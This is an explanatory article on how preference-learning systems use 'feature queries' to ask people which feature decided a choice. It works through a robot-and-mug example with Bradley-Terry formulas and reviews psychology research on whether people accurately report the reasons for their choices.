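# People naming the wrong features when explaining their preferences to learning systems

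## How a learning system asks which feature mattered, and how the answer can be wrong

Preference learning methods infer what a person wants from the choices they make. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write the goal down themselves, for example when a household robot should carry things the way its owner likes. The system shows two options, the person picks one, and after many picks the system has a formula that scores new options roughly as the person would. Some systems also ask which feature of the options was responsible for the choice. A good answer makes many further questions unnecessary. But people sometimes name a feature that had little to do with their choice, leave out the one that mattered, or use a word that doesn't match anything the system measures.

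### From choices to weights

Researchers call the scoring formula a *reward function*. In most work on questions of this kind it is a weighted sum. A *feature* is something the system can measure about an option, such as its speed, and a *weight* is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the reward or takes from it:

reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The features the system can measure make up its *candidate feature set*. Designers write this set by hand, train a model to find it, or have a language model extract it from a description of the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Four features matter: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a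 marker, which are irrelevant to the task and should end up with a weight of zero.

The system has the list and lacks the weights. It estimates them from *comparisons*, questions asking which of two options the person prefers. The usual link between weights and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the gap between their rewards:

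P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

When the gap in reward is zero, a person is equally likely to choose either option. As the gap grows, the probability of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches one. β is the *rationality coefficient*. When β is zero, answers are random, and the higher it is, the more reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. Many presentations leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

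The formula simplifies how people choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), on the method of that name for tuning language models, treats it as the canonical starting point and a useful approximation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind it, that only differences in reward affect a choice and that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C), and says that neither holds in practice. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a near-even split of answers may mean that two options are about equally good, or that people did not look closely enough to tell them apart.

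A learner that tracks its uncertainty assigns a probability to every set of weights it considers. Before an answer comes in, these probabilities are its *prior*. The learner then multiplies each one by the probability that a person with those weights would give that answer, and rescales the results so they sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next question.

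### A robot, a mug and a laptop

For example, a robot might carry a mug across a desk. The person's true weights, which the robot doesn't know, are 3 for distance from a laptop, 1 for smoothness and 0.5 for speed. The robot shows the person two paths. Path A stays farther from the laptop than path B and is slightly smoother, but it is much slower.

| Feature | Weight | Path A minus path B | Contribution |
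|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 3 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Smoothness | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Speed | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

A feature's *contribution* is its weight times the difference in its value between the two options. The contributions here add up to +0.9, and with a rationality coefficient of 1, the formula gives path A a probability of 0.71. If the person were shown this pair many times, they would pick A about seven times in ten and B the rest, even if what matters to them stayed the same.

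The *decisive feature* is the one with the largest contribution, ignoring sign. Here it is distance from the laptop. If both paths had kept the same distance from it, the other two contributions would sum to −0.3, A's probability would fall to 0.43, and B would become the likelier pick. Equal smoothness would put A at 0.67, and equal speed would raise it to 0.80, so A would remain the likelier pick in either case. Yet anyone watching the two paths would probably notice speed first, because the paths differ on it by a full unit, even though speed counted against the path the person chose.

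(Ignoring the sign has an odd consequence in other cases. Two modest advantages can outweigh one larger drawback, and then the decisive feature is the drawback, a reason against the winning option.)

### What a choice leaves open

Suppose the robot considers only three kinds of person and starts by thinking them equally likely. The first has the true weights. The second doesn't care about the laptop and mildly dislikes speed, with weights of 0, 1 and −0.7. The third also doesn't care about the laptop but loves speed, with weights of 0, 1 and 3. The person picks path A. The third kind of person would have done so with a probability of only 0.06, so the robot's probability for that kind drops from a third to 0.04. For the second kind, the contributions are 0, +0.2 and +0.7, which add up to 0.9, the same total as for the true weights. The first two kinds would therefore pick A with the same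 probability. The robot's probability for each rises to 0.48, and showing the same two paths a hundred more times would not separate them.

This choice reduced the robot's uncertainty by a little under 0.4 bits, where one bit is the information revealed by the toss of a fair coin. A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses that limit to show that ranking *n* items that differ along *d* dimensions takes at least on the order of 2*d* × log₂ *n* comparisons, even if every answer gives a full bit. Finer answers help somewhat. In simulations in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), using the reply "about equal" improved learning in three of four tasks, but the learner still gets no direct information about why the person gave that answer.

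Papers in this literature often use the example of a mug and a laptop, usually to show that a demonstration leaves out the person's reason for it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues imagine a woman who shows a robot how to keep a cup away from her laptop. From that one demonstration, the robot could just as well conclude that she wants the cup upright or that she prefers curved paths. Asking her to state the weight of each feature would be more direct, but Bobu and colleagues regard people as unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences.

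*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) brought the *feature query* into reward learning from earlier work on training classifiers and teaching robots skills. The program showed people two ways a simulated car could drive and asked which they preferred. It then asked the feature query, "Which feature is most responsible for the difference in your preference" between the two. The reward had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. People who were unsure could skip the second question, and the program then learned from their choice alone. It used a formula much like Bradley-Terry to turn each feature answer into evidence about the reward's weights.

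Ten students trained the car twice, once with 20 plain comparisons and once with 20 comparisons that each came with a feature query. In ten test environments, they preferred the driving learned with feature queries 74% of the time. The sample was small, and all the students had driving experience and were comfortable with the questions. Still, it is easy to see why designers like the idea, because in the mug example the single word "laptop" would distinguish between the two kinds of person that the choice alone left equally likely.

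Later systems ask in other formats, and the format affects which mistakes people can make. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues collected 350 comparisons between paths of an off-road robot. People ticked reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness", and they could tick several. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues asked people choosing between mushrooms to describe in their own words which features mattered to their choice.

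### Three kinds of wrong answer

Asked why path A was better, the person with the mug might say "the speed". Speed is the *salient feature*, the one that is easy to notice, so a person looking back on the two paths may well name it. But speed actually counted against path A. A robot that takes the answer at face value will reject the true weights and conclude that the person dislikes speed. It will then carry the mug slowly and disregard the laptop, although the person wanted it to move quickly and take the laptop into account.

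Or the person might say that A was smoother. That is true and did count in A's favour, but the reply leaves out the laptop, which counted six times as much. A feature that affects the preference but goes unnamed is an *omitted feature*, and the omission matters most when that feature was decisive. If the query accepts only one feature, naming the wrong one and omitting the right one are the same mistake. With tick-boxes or free description they are separate mistakes, because an answer can be entirely true and still leave out the main reason.

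When a person leaves out a feature that matters to them, the system can't easily detect the omission. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) examines the equivalent problem for demonstrations. A person teaching a robot to carry a cup concentrates on keeping it upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The laptop may not matter to this person, or steering the cup may have taken all their attention. The paper's model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, and when that coefficient is close to zero, any weight on the feature fits the demonstrations equally well. Similarly, when a person asked which feature mattered doesn't mention one, it may not matter to them, or their attention may have been elsewhere.

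The third mistake can happen even when people know their own reasons. A person may say, correctly, that path A "felt more careful", but the robot measures three things, and "careful" could mean distance from the laptop, smoothness, low speed or some blend of them. The problem is worse if the person cares about the mug's tilt and says so, because this robot doesn't measure tilt and so has no weight to adjust. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes designers can explain the features to users, and that this assumption will not always hold. Bobu, Peng and colleagues, in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2023), doubt that it could hold in general, because they consider it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person and say that hand-made lists will inevitably lack some.

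### Deciding one choice and mattering in general

A feature query is about what decided one particular choice, but people can easily hear it as a question about what they care about in general. The two questions have different answers whenever the options hardly differ on something important. Suppose the robot shows two new paths that pass the laptop at the same distance and otherwise differ as before. The weight on laptop distance is still 3, but it is multiplied by a difference of zero, so the feature cannot favour either path. Speed now decides the choice, even though it has the smallest weight of the three. A person who answers "the laptop" has answered the query wrongly, even though the answer accurately describes their values. Similarly, travellers who put safety above everything will choose between two airlines with equally good safety records by price or departure time.

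Psychologists call the two sides of this distinction *global* and *local* importance. Global importance is how much a feature matters to a person in general, and local importance is how much it matters given the options at hand. *Attribute value functions as global interpretations of attribute* (2012) traces the distinction to Goldstein's work in 1990. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between complicated alternatives, reached a similar point. Parnell and Trainor, in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (2009), argue that asking how important a feature is, without saying how far the options vary on it, is an inadequately defined question. They propose using the *swing weight*, which is the value of moving a feature from the worst level under consideration to the best. For two options, this is close to a contribution in the mug example, since it combines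 how much each unit of a feature matters with how many units the options differ by.

People do not make this adjustment when simply asked how important a feature is. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments that varied the range of outcomes on a feature. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Methods that made people think about specific trade-offs or swings did better, but still fell short of what the theory requires. *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement* (Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues, 2007) reviews the ten most common ways of measuring importance and finds that they often disagree, in large part because they measure different things under one name. None of these studies tested a robot's feature query, but they make it likely that some people will answer such a query with their general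 values.

The learner can make the opposite mistake. If the person correctly says that speed decided between the two new paths, the robot should not conclude that speed has the largest weight, because the paths differed a lot on speed and not at all on the laptop. A choice between options that agree on a feature gives no information about that feature's weight. Similarly, Merker and colleagues conclude that if two paths agree on every feature the person is attending to, the person's answer gives no information.

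Views differ on how much a designer should trust people's answers about which features mattered. Those who build feature queries mostly think people can report their reasons, with some noise that a statistical model can absorb. A more sceptical view is that people often lack access to their reasons and name whatever is noticeable or sounds plausible. The errors would then lean in a consistent direction, and collecting more answers would not average them out. A third view is that people know well enough what moved them, but their words do not match what the system measures.

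The disagreement raises practical questions about how the robot should use a person's answer. If the person never mentions the laptop, may the robot treat it as unimportant, and if not, how much weight should it keep on the laptop? If the person says "speed" but keeps choosing the path that avoids the laptop, should the robot follow the stated answer or the choices? Can further comparisons expose a wrong answer, and how much damage follows if the robot optimises for one?

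## The view that people can say which features they weighed

Engineers who ask feature queries assume that people know something about how they chose. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices, and many psychologists came to agree. The best evidence against this view comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025). In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, they ran five studies with 1,144 people and found that those who had made a long series of choices had, on average, a fairly accurate idea of how much weight they had given each feature.

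### A hundred choices, then a question

In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options, with a table showing how the options compared on nine features. Two of these studies used hypothetical homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it later.

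Participants then rated how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers also asked them to tick the features they had used and pick the one they had used most, because some people choose by a single feature and a graded scale would suit them badly. Morris and colleagues combined these answers into a *stated weight* for each feature. They also computed *fitted weights*, the weights that best explain a person's 100 choices under a set of statistical models. These models turn rewards into choices much as Bradley-Terry does. They correlated the two sets of weights for each person. A correlation of 1 means that the stated weights rise and fall exactly in line with the fitted ones, and 0 means no such relation.

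The mean correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stated weights differed from the fitted ones by about 0.12 on average for homes and 0.21 for films.

About half of the people choosing homes used only one feature, and anyone in that group who could say which one scored a perfect correlation. Without them, the mean correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, so they account for little of the result. People might also have scored well by knowing which features they had ignored. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with only the three features that each person weighted most, and got 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. The figure for films is noticeably lower, which suggests that people had a rougher idea of how the film features they used ranked against each other.

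Participants were less good at describing their method of choosing. Some people choose by one feature, some give equal weight to every feature they consider, and some note only which option is better on each feature, not by how much. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported whether they had used each of these shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues' main criticism of older research concerns these shortcuts. Experimenters in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, but only 40% of the people in the new studies chose that way. Someone who chooses between homes by counting the features on which each is better, and says so, will look mistaken to a researcher who assumes that the size of each difference mattered. Most of the older samples were also small groups of students with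 nothing at stake. The criticism of the weighted sum also applies to reward learning, where that formula is still the standard assumption and can make an honest answer about features look wrong.

### Knowing or guessing

People could report their weights accurately without any special access to their own reasons. They might infer the weights from their past choices, or rely on common knowledge, such as that most renters care about size. To test this, Morris and colleagues had observers each go through one participant's 100 choices and then report that person's weights. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, yet their mean correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes (to about 0.63) and 0.25 for films (to about 0.32).

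For homes, then, an attentive stranger could work out most of what people knew about their own choices. But people also knew something the stranger could not work out, and for films this made a large difference. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably comes from introspection. They concede that people may instead have drawn on memories of earlier choices or on theories about themselves, although participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. The source hardly matters to a designer, as long as people's answers provide information that their choices don't.

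A statistical model can also estimate the weights from a person's choices, but simulations by Morris and colleagues showed that it needs many choices to do so accurately. Few owners of a household robot would answer a hundred comparisons. If a few minutes of questions yield weights that correlate at 0.8 with those estimated from the comparisons, asking is a much better use of the owner's time.

Specialists expected people to do worse than they did. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were furthest off, with a mean of 0.32. The specialists weren't pessimistic about everything, though. On average, they guessed that 36% of people would describe their own method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

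However, the task made reporting easy. The table listed all nine features at every choice, and so did the questions afterwards. Participants never had to think of a feature unprompted, so the studies did not test whether people leave out something that mattered. Participants also could not answer the questions with a word that matched no feature in the fitted model. Before these questions, they described their choices in their own words, but Morris and colleagues did not analyse those descriptions. Morris and colleagues consider it plausible that people are less aware of a feature's influence when nobody has stated the feature explicitly.

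Their questions also concerned weights over a hundred choices, whereas a feature query is about what decided a single choice. The two homes in a pair always differed substantially on every feature, so participants never compared two homes that matched on a feature they cared about. If anything, the results support asking people for their weights directly, which Bobu and colleagues thought unreliable.

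Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave them tests and questionnaires, including one on how much insight people believe they have into themselves, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. A designer therefore can't use such a questionnaire to tell whose answers to trust.

### Predicting the next choice

A robot has to predict choices that a person has not made yet. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, tested how well people's stated weights predict such choices. In their first study, 239 people chose 14 times among three homes described by six features, stated their weights as percentages, and did the same with new homes a day or two later. Weights stated in one session predicted about 81% of choices in the other, compared with about 83% for weights fitted to people's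 choices and a third for guessing. The stated weights were also more stable, with an average correlation between sessions of 0.76, against 0.47 for the fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of the fitted weights' instability to people applying their preferences inconsistently from one day to the next.

Cash and Oppenheimer found that stated and fitted weights correlated at about 0.54 within a session. This correlation and the 0.80 from Morris's team measure different things. Morris's team checked, for each person, whether the nine stated weights lined up with the fitted ones. Cash and Oppenheimer checked, for each feature, whether the people who said they cared most about it also gave it the most weight in their choices. Knowing what everybody cares about helps only with Morris's test.

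Cash and Oppenheimer, in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, applied the same method to choosing a high school. The stated and fitted weights had average correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 and predicted different schools in 16% to 21% of decisions, although people again had the features in front of them. The researchers concluded that parents don't have particularly strong knowledge of what influences their choices. This is a gloomier conclusion than that of the study of homes, even though the two sets of weights disagreed in about 16% of choices there too. That rate is modest compared with the two-thirds that random answers would produce, but it is still worrying if a child's schooling depends on the choice.

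People seem to be worse at reporting influences they didn't mean to weigh. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks designed to induce 11 well-known biases, such as anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it. Afterwards people said whether and how each bias had affected them. The correlations between their reports and the actual effects were between 0.3 and 0.45, well above zero but far below the figures for homes.

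### A formula for feature answers

To learn from a feature answer, a robot needs to know how likely a person with given weights would be to give it. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature with the largest contribution, and that the chance of naming a feature grows exponentially with the size of its contribution:

P(naming feature *i*) = e^(β × |contribution of *i*|) / sum of e^(β × |contribution|) over all features

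The vertical bars mean the sign doesn't count. β is again a rationality coefficient, but separate from the one for comparisons, because a person may choose well but explain poorly. In the mug example, the contributions were +1.2 for distance from the laptop, +0.2 for smoothness and −0.5 for speed. The table gives the chance of each answer when β is 2, for the mug's owner and for someone who would have picked path A equally often but doesn't care about the laptop and mildly dislikes speed.

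| Answer | Mug's owner (true weights) | Person who dislikes speed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Smoothness | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Speed | 0.18 | 0.62 |

After the owner chose path A, the robot gave each of these two kinds of person a probability of 0.48. If the owner now says "the laptop", the probability of the true weights rises to 0.83. If the owner says "speed" by mistake, it falls to 0.20.

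Basu and colleagues give two versions of the formula. In their main statement of the model, they multiply the weight by the absolute difference between the options, so a disliked feature gets a negative score and becomes less likely to be named the more it matters. The person who dislikes speed would then say "speed" only 9% of the time, even though speed decided their choice. To estimate β from people's answers, they used the version above, which avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the whole product.

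Under this formula the decisive feature is always the most likely answer, so correct answers tend to outweigh mistakes as answers accumulate. Suppose the mug's owner answers ten times, independently, about the same two paths and says "laptop" seven times, "speed" twice and "smoothness" once, which is about what the formula predicts. A robot that initially assigned equal probability to the two kinds of person would then give the true weights odds of about 1,900 to 1, despite the three wrong answers.

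Basu and colleagues tested the method on simulated drivers before they tried it on real ones. Adding feature queries to comparisons made learning faster, both when the simulated answers were perfect and when they were noisy. To see what happens when the program's noise estimate is wrong, the researchers kept its coefficient at 2.5 while the simulated people ranged from naming features at random to never making a mistake. At worst, the program did about as well as it would have with comparisons alone, so worthless feature answers did little harm beyond the time spent asking. A pilot with a few real people had put the coefficient at 3.8, so the setting of 2.5 allowed for more noise than the pilot had found.

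But the errors in these simulations were all random, so no simulated driver habitually named whatever was easiest to notice. A mug owner who said "speed" every time would steadily push the robot towards the wrong weights, and the robot would need a different model of the errors to allow for such a habit.

The study with ten students is therefore more informative, because real people could make either kind of mistake. The students preferred the driving learned with feature queries 74% of the time and rated it as closer to what they wanted.

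It is unclear, though, how much of the gain came from the feature answers themselves. In the pilot, Basu and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people answered comparisons more reliably when a feature query came with them. The coefficient for comparisons was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. For two options whose rewards differ by 0.9, as in the mug example, people would pick the better one 99% of the time with feature queries and 81% without. Most participants thought answering the feature queries had helped them compare. But the program with feature queries also tended to show pairs that differed on only a few features, which are easier to judge. Better comparisons may explain part of the 74%.

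### Letting people say "I don't know"

Basu and colleagues studied the option of skipping a feature query, which the students also had, by simulating people who skipped whenever no feature stood out. The simulated people skipped if the formula gave every feature a chance of being named between about 0.08 and 0.21. With seven features, equal chances would be 0.14 each.

In a test with one set of true weights, allowing skips raised the probability that the program gave to weights close to the truth from about 0.6 to 0.8. The figure dropped to 0.23 when the researchers also let the program anticipate skips in choosing its next question, although this should have helped further, and the program did no better than with comparisons alone. The researchers suspect that their rule for selecting questions works badly with this model of skipping. At least with that rule, it is better to offer the option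 to skip without planning questions around it.

If people skip when no feature stands out, then "I don't know" is evidence against any weights that would make one feature dominate. The program ignores this evidence and updates only on the comparison. The option to skip also helps only when people notice their doubts, so a mug owner who vividly remembers how slow path A was has no reason to use it.

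### Reasons in newer systems

Later researchers have kept much of this trust in people's answers. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward function for a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task the larger cube always had the same colour, so the choices could not show whether size or colour mattered. After the researchers swapped the colours, a learner trained only on choices predicted the preferred option 60% of the time on the cube-picking task, while one also given the reason "the cube is larger" did so 82% of the time.

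That is a large gain from one short phrase, but a program supplied the phrase, which was always right. For a second set of tasks, Hwang and colleagues drew the reasons from a formula much like Basu's, except that it keeps the signs, so it is unlikely to pick a feature that counted against the chosen option. In the mug example, with the coefficient still at 2, keeping the signs would cut the chance of "speed" from 0.18 to 0.03. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable reasons and that real ones may be noisy.

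Results with reasons from real people are harder to interpret. Nayak and colleagues trained an off-road robot on people's choices and the reasons they ticked for them. Three annotators then judged pairs of paths without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the robot's paths 33% of the time when it had learned from choices alone, and 65% when it had also learned from the reasons. But a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards, used without the reasons, reached 68%, and using both gave 67%. When the learned reward had more influence on the robot, the penalty alone reached 82% and the reasons alone 67%. With only 350 comparisons to learn from, the reasons may have helped mainly by stabilizing the reward function. If so, the gain is weak evidence that people ticked the right ones.

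## The view that people often explain their choices with the wrong feature

A program asks which feature was responsible after the person has already chosen. Many psychologists think people often make up their reasons at this point. On this view, they look at what they picked, find a sensible reason for picking it, and sincerely believe it was their actual reason. The mug's owner could therefore name speed without lying or being careless, and could make the same mistake every time.

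### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. All four pairs were identical, yet people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that shoppers habitually look at everything on offer before choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

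They explain these answers by proposing that people consider what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than recalling how they decided. A stocking's knit or sheerness sounds like a reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may only have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody they strongly disliked had come.

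If people work out the explanations of their choices from general knowledge, a stranger should be able to give the same ones. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their answers about her intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the details' actual effects. The correlations were −0.31 for how likeable she seemed, 0.14 for how sympathetic and 0.11 for how flexible. Other participants, who heard only a summary of the details, gave much the same answers and were about as accurate.

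Nisbett and Wilson think the readers did well on intelligence because their culture has clear ideas about what should count as a sign of it. This is a problem for feature queries even when people answer correctly. If the mug's owner says "the laptop" only because everyone knows that coffee and laptops don't mix, the robot has learned what people in general consider a good reason, which its designer could have written down without asking.

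### Objections to the evidence

The job applicant experiment is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, so a single detail can change it greatly, and averages can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

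By the late 1980s the debate had stalled. The psychologist Peter White considered the theory untestable as it stood. Researchers could not establish how much introspection had contributed to an answer, and an accurate answer did not prove that it had contributed. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes White's verdict at length.

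Nisbett and Wilson had themselves conceded that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some passers-by might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. An influence that people failed to mention may also not have been the main one. In another of their experiments, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean" and "moon" were later more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the memorised words raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. About half of the students who gave an expected answer would therefore have given it anyway, and for them "Tide is the best-known detergent" may have been a good explanation.

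*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more recent objection, that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Someone may be able to observe how they compare stockings without knowing that position made them favour one pair. This may defend introspection, but it does little to support feature queries, which are about the cause.

A bigger limitation for feature queries is that the stockings were identical. No feature of a stocking could have decided the choice, so whichever one a person named was wrong. Two paths a robot might take with a mug do differ, and people may well name the right difference. The robot's query is most like the stocking study when its owner likes both paths about equally. The passers-by answered so readily that an option to skip the question might not have helped much.

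### Reasons for a choice the person didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving a false reason for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and either at once or afterwards in no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

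Some reasons could only have come from the photograph in the participant's hand, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said it was because of her dark hair. Others fitted only the face the participant had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found the reasons for swapped and unswapped choices equally detailed, emotional and confident. In a follow-up with 80 more people, Johansson and colleagues used word counts and software that maps similarities in meaning to compare 163 reasons for swapped faces with 228 for ordinary choices. They again found very few differences.

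Johansson's team raised the possibility that ordinary reasons are mostly invented too, since people seem to invent reasons so easily. The resemblance between invented and ordinary reasons doesn't establish this, because a true reason can be just as long and detailed as a false one, and stated just as confidently. But it does mean that a designer probably can't identify invented reasons by reading them.

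Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on a task that companies use to train language models. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of answers from an AI system and chose the better one. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, under a heading that labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Annotators pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

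Wu had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, and then checked the results by hand.

| What the annotator wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they had selected | 9% |
| A reason that fits the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the rejected answer on the page | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either answer in particular | 35.5% |

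One annotator had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer became associated with the morning star. The answer swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

These results show that people can give a fluent reason for an answer they rejected, but the 91% figure is a poor guide to how often they do so. Only the 21% clearly took their reason from the rejected answer. In the 111 undetected cases where the reason was specific enough to trace, 62% of the reasons fitted the annotator's real choice. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the annotator said outright that the answer was the wrong one, though 40% of annotators showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

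Researchers disagree about whether the others really failed to notice. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the faces experiment had confirmed the effect, and that participants hadn't just been afraid to say something odd was going on. Wu cites more recent work, based partly on measurements of people's pupils, which suggests some people do register a swap without reporting it.

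None of these experiments measured how often ordinary feature answers are wrong. In a feature query, nobody swaps the options, and people can usually see both. Someone who looks for a good point in the path they chose will at least find one that the path has. That point may still not be the reason for their choice, as when the mug's owner says that path A was smoother. The owner could also notice that the path was slow and treat slowness as an advantage, much as the participant did with the dark hair.

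### Parents choosing schools

Research on school choice involves no trickery and is closer to what a preference learner does. In one of Cash and Oppenheimer's school studies, 202 parents of high-school-aged children each made 14 choices among three hypothetical schools, described by seven features such as graduation rate and average test score. They then rated each feature's importance to them from 1 to 9 and stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on it. On average, the ratings correlated at 0.39 with the weights fitted to their choices, and the percentages at 0.54. Replacing the fitted weights with the stated percentages changed the predicted choice in 16% of cases.

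The correlations are well below the average of 0.80 or more that Morris and colleagues reported for homes, and the one for ratings is also below their 0.57 for films. This is partly because Cash and Oppenheimer compared parents with one another on each feature, whereas Morris and colleagues looked at each person separately. A parent who knew their own priorities perfectly could still look inaccurate in a comparison between parents, for example by rating every feature highly when others used the whole scale.

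The fitted weights are also inexact, because each person made only 14 choices. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who chose exactly as their stated percentages implied, the average correlation was still only 0.77. The real parents' 0.54 is clearly lower, but the gap is about half as large as it would be against a perfect correlation of 1.

Another problem with the importance ratings is that the fitted weights depended on how much the schools varied on each feature, but the rating question didn't mention this variation. A parent who answered according to their general values would therefore seem to lack self-knowledge.

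Even after these allowances, the parents' answers contained substantial errors. But the 16% doesn't show that the stated weights were the wrong ones, because it compares two sets of predictions with each other. In some of those cases, the stated weights may have been closer to what the parent wanted.

### Why people name the wrong feature

Wrong answers have several causes, which don't all favour the same feature.

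The simplest reason people name the wrong feature is that it differs visibly between the options. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate when the real influence comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and when there are few other plausible influences. For the mug's owner, speed is another plausible influence because the two paths differ so much in speed. The owner is less likely to mention the laptop, because path A's main advantage is that the mug didn't pass close to it, and Nisbett and Wilson note that people rarely attribute influence to something that didn't happen.

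Basu's formula for feature answers makes no allowance for this, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the rationality coefficient is still 2, but the chance of naming a feature also grows exponentially with the visible difference between the paths, multiplied by 3. (The 3 is only for illustration, and one unit is assumed to be equally visible for every feature.)

| Answer from the mug's owner | Contribution only | Contribution and visible difference |
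|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Smoothness | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Speed | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The owner still says "laptop" about four times in ten. But suppose the robot uses the original formula and starts by giving equal probability to the true weights and those of the person who dislikes speed. After ten answers, four "laptop" and six "speed", it will favour the wrong person by about 3.5 to 1. More answers will make it more confident in this mistake, and after a hundred in the expected proportions, the odds against the true weights will be more than a million to one.

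A second cause is that some wrong reasons sound plausible. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he had found to be useless. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. The twirled weight resembled the solution more closely than the swinging cord did, so it sounded like a more plausible reason.

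The feature that seems the most plausible reason for a choice may not be the most visible one. An owner who chose a path for its speed might say "the laptop", because protecting a laptop is an obvious reason to carry coffee carefully. People from the same culture share ideas about which reasons are plausible, so they will tend to make the same mistake, and pooling answers from many households won't remove it.

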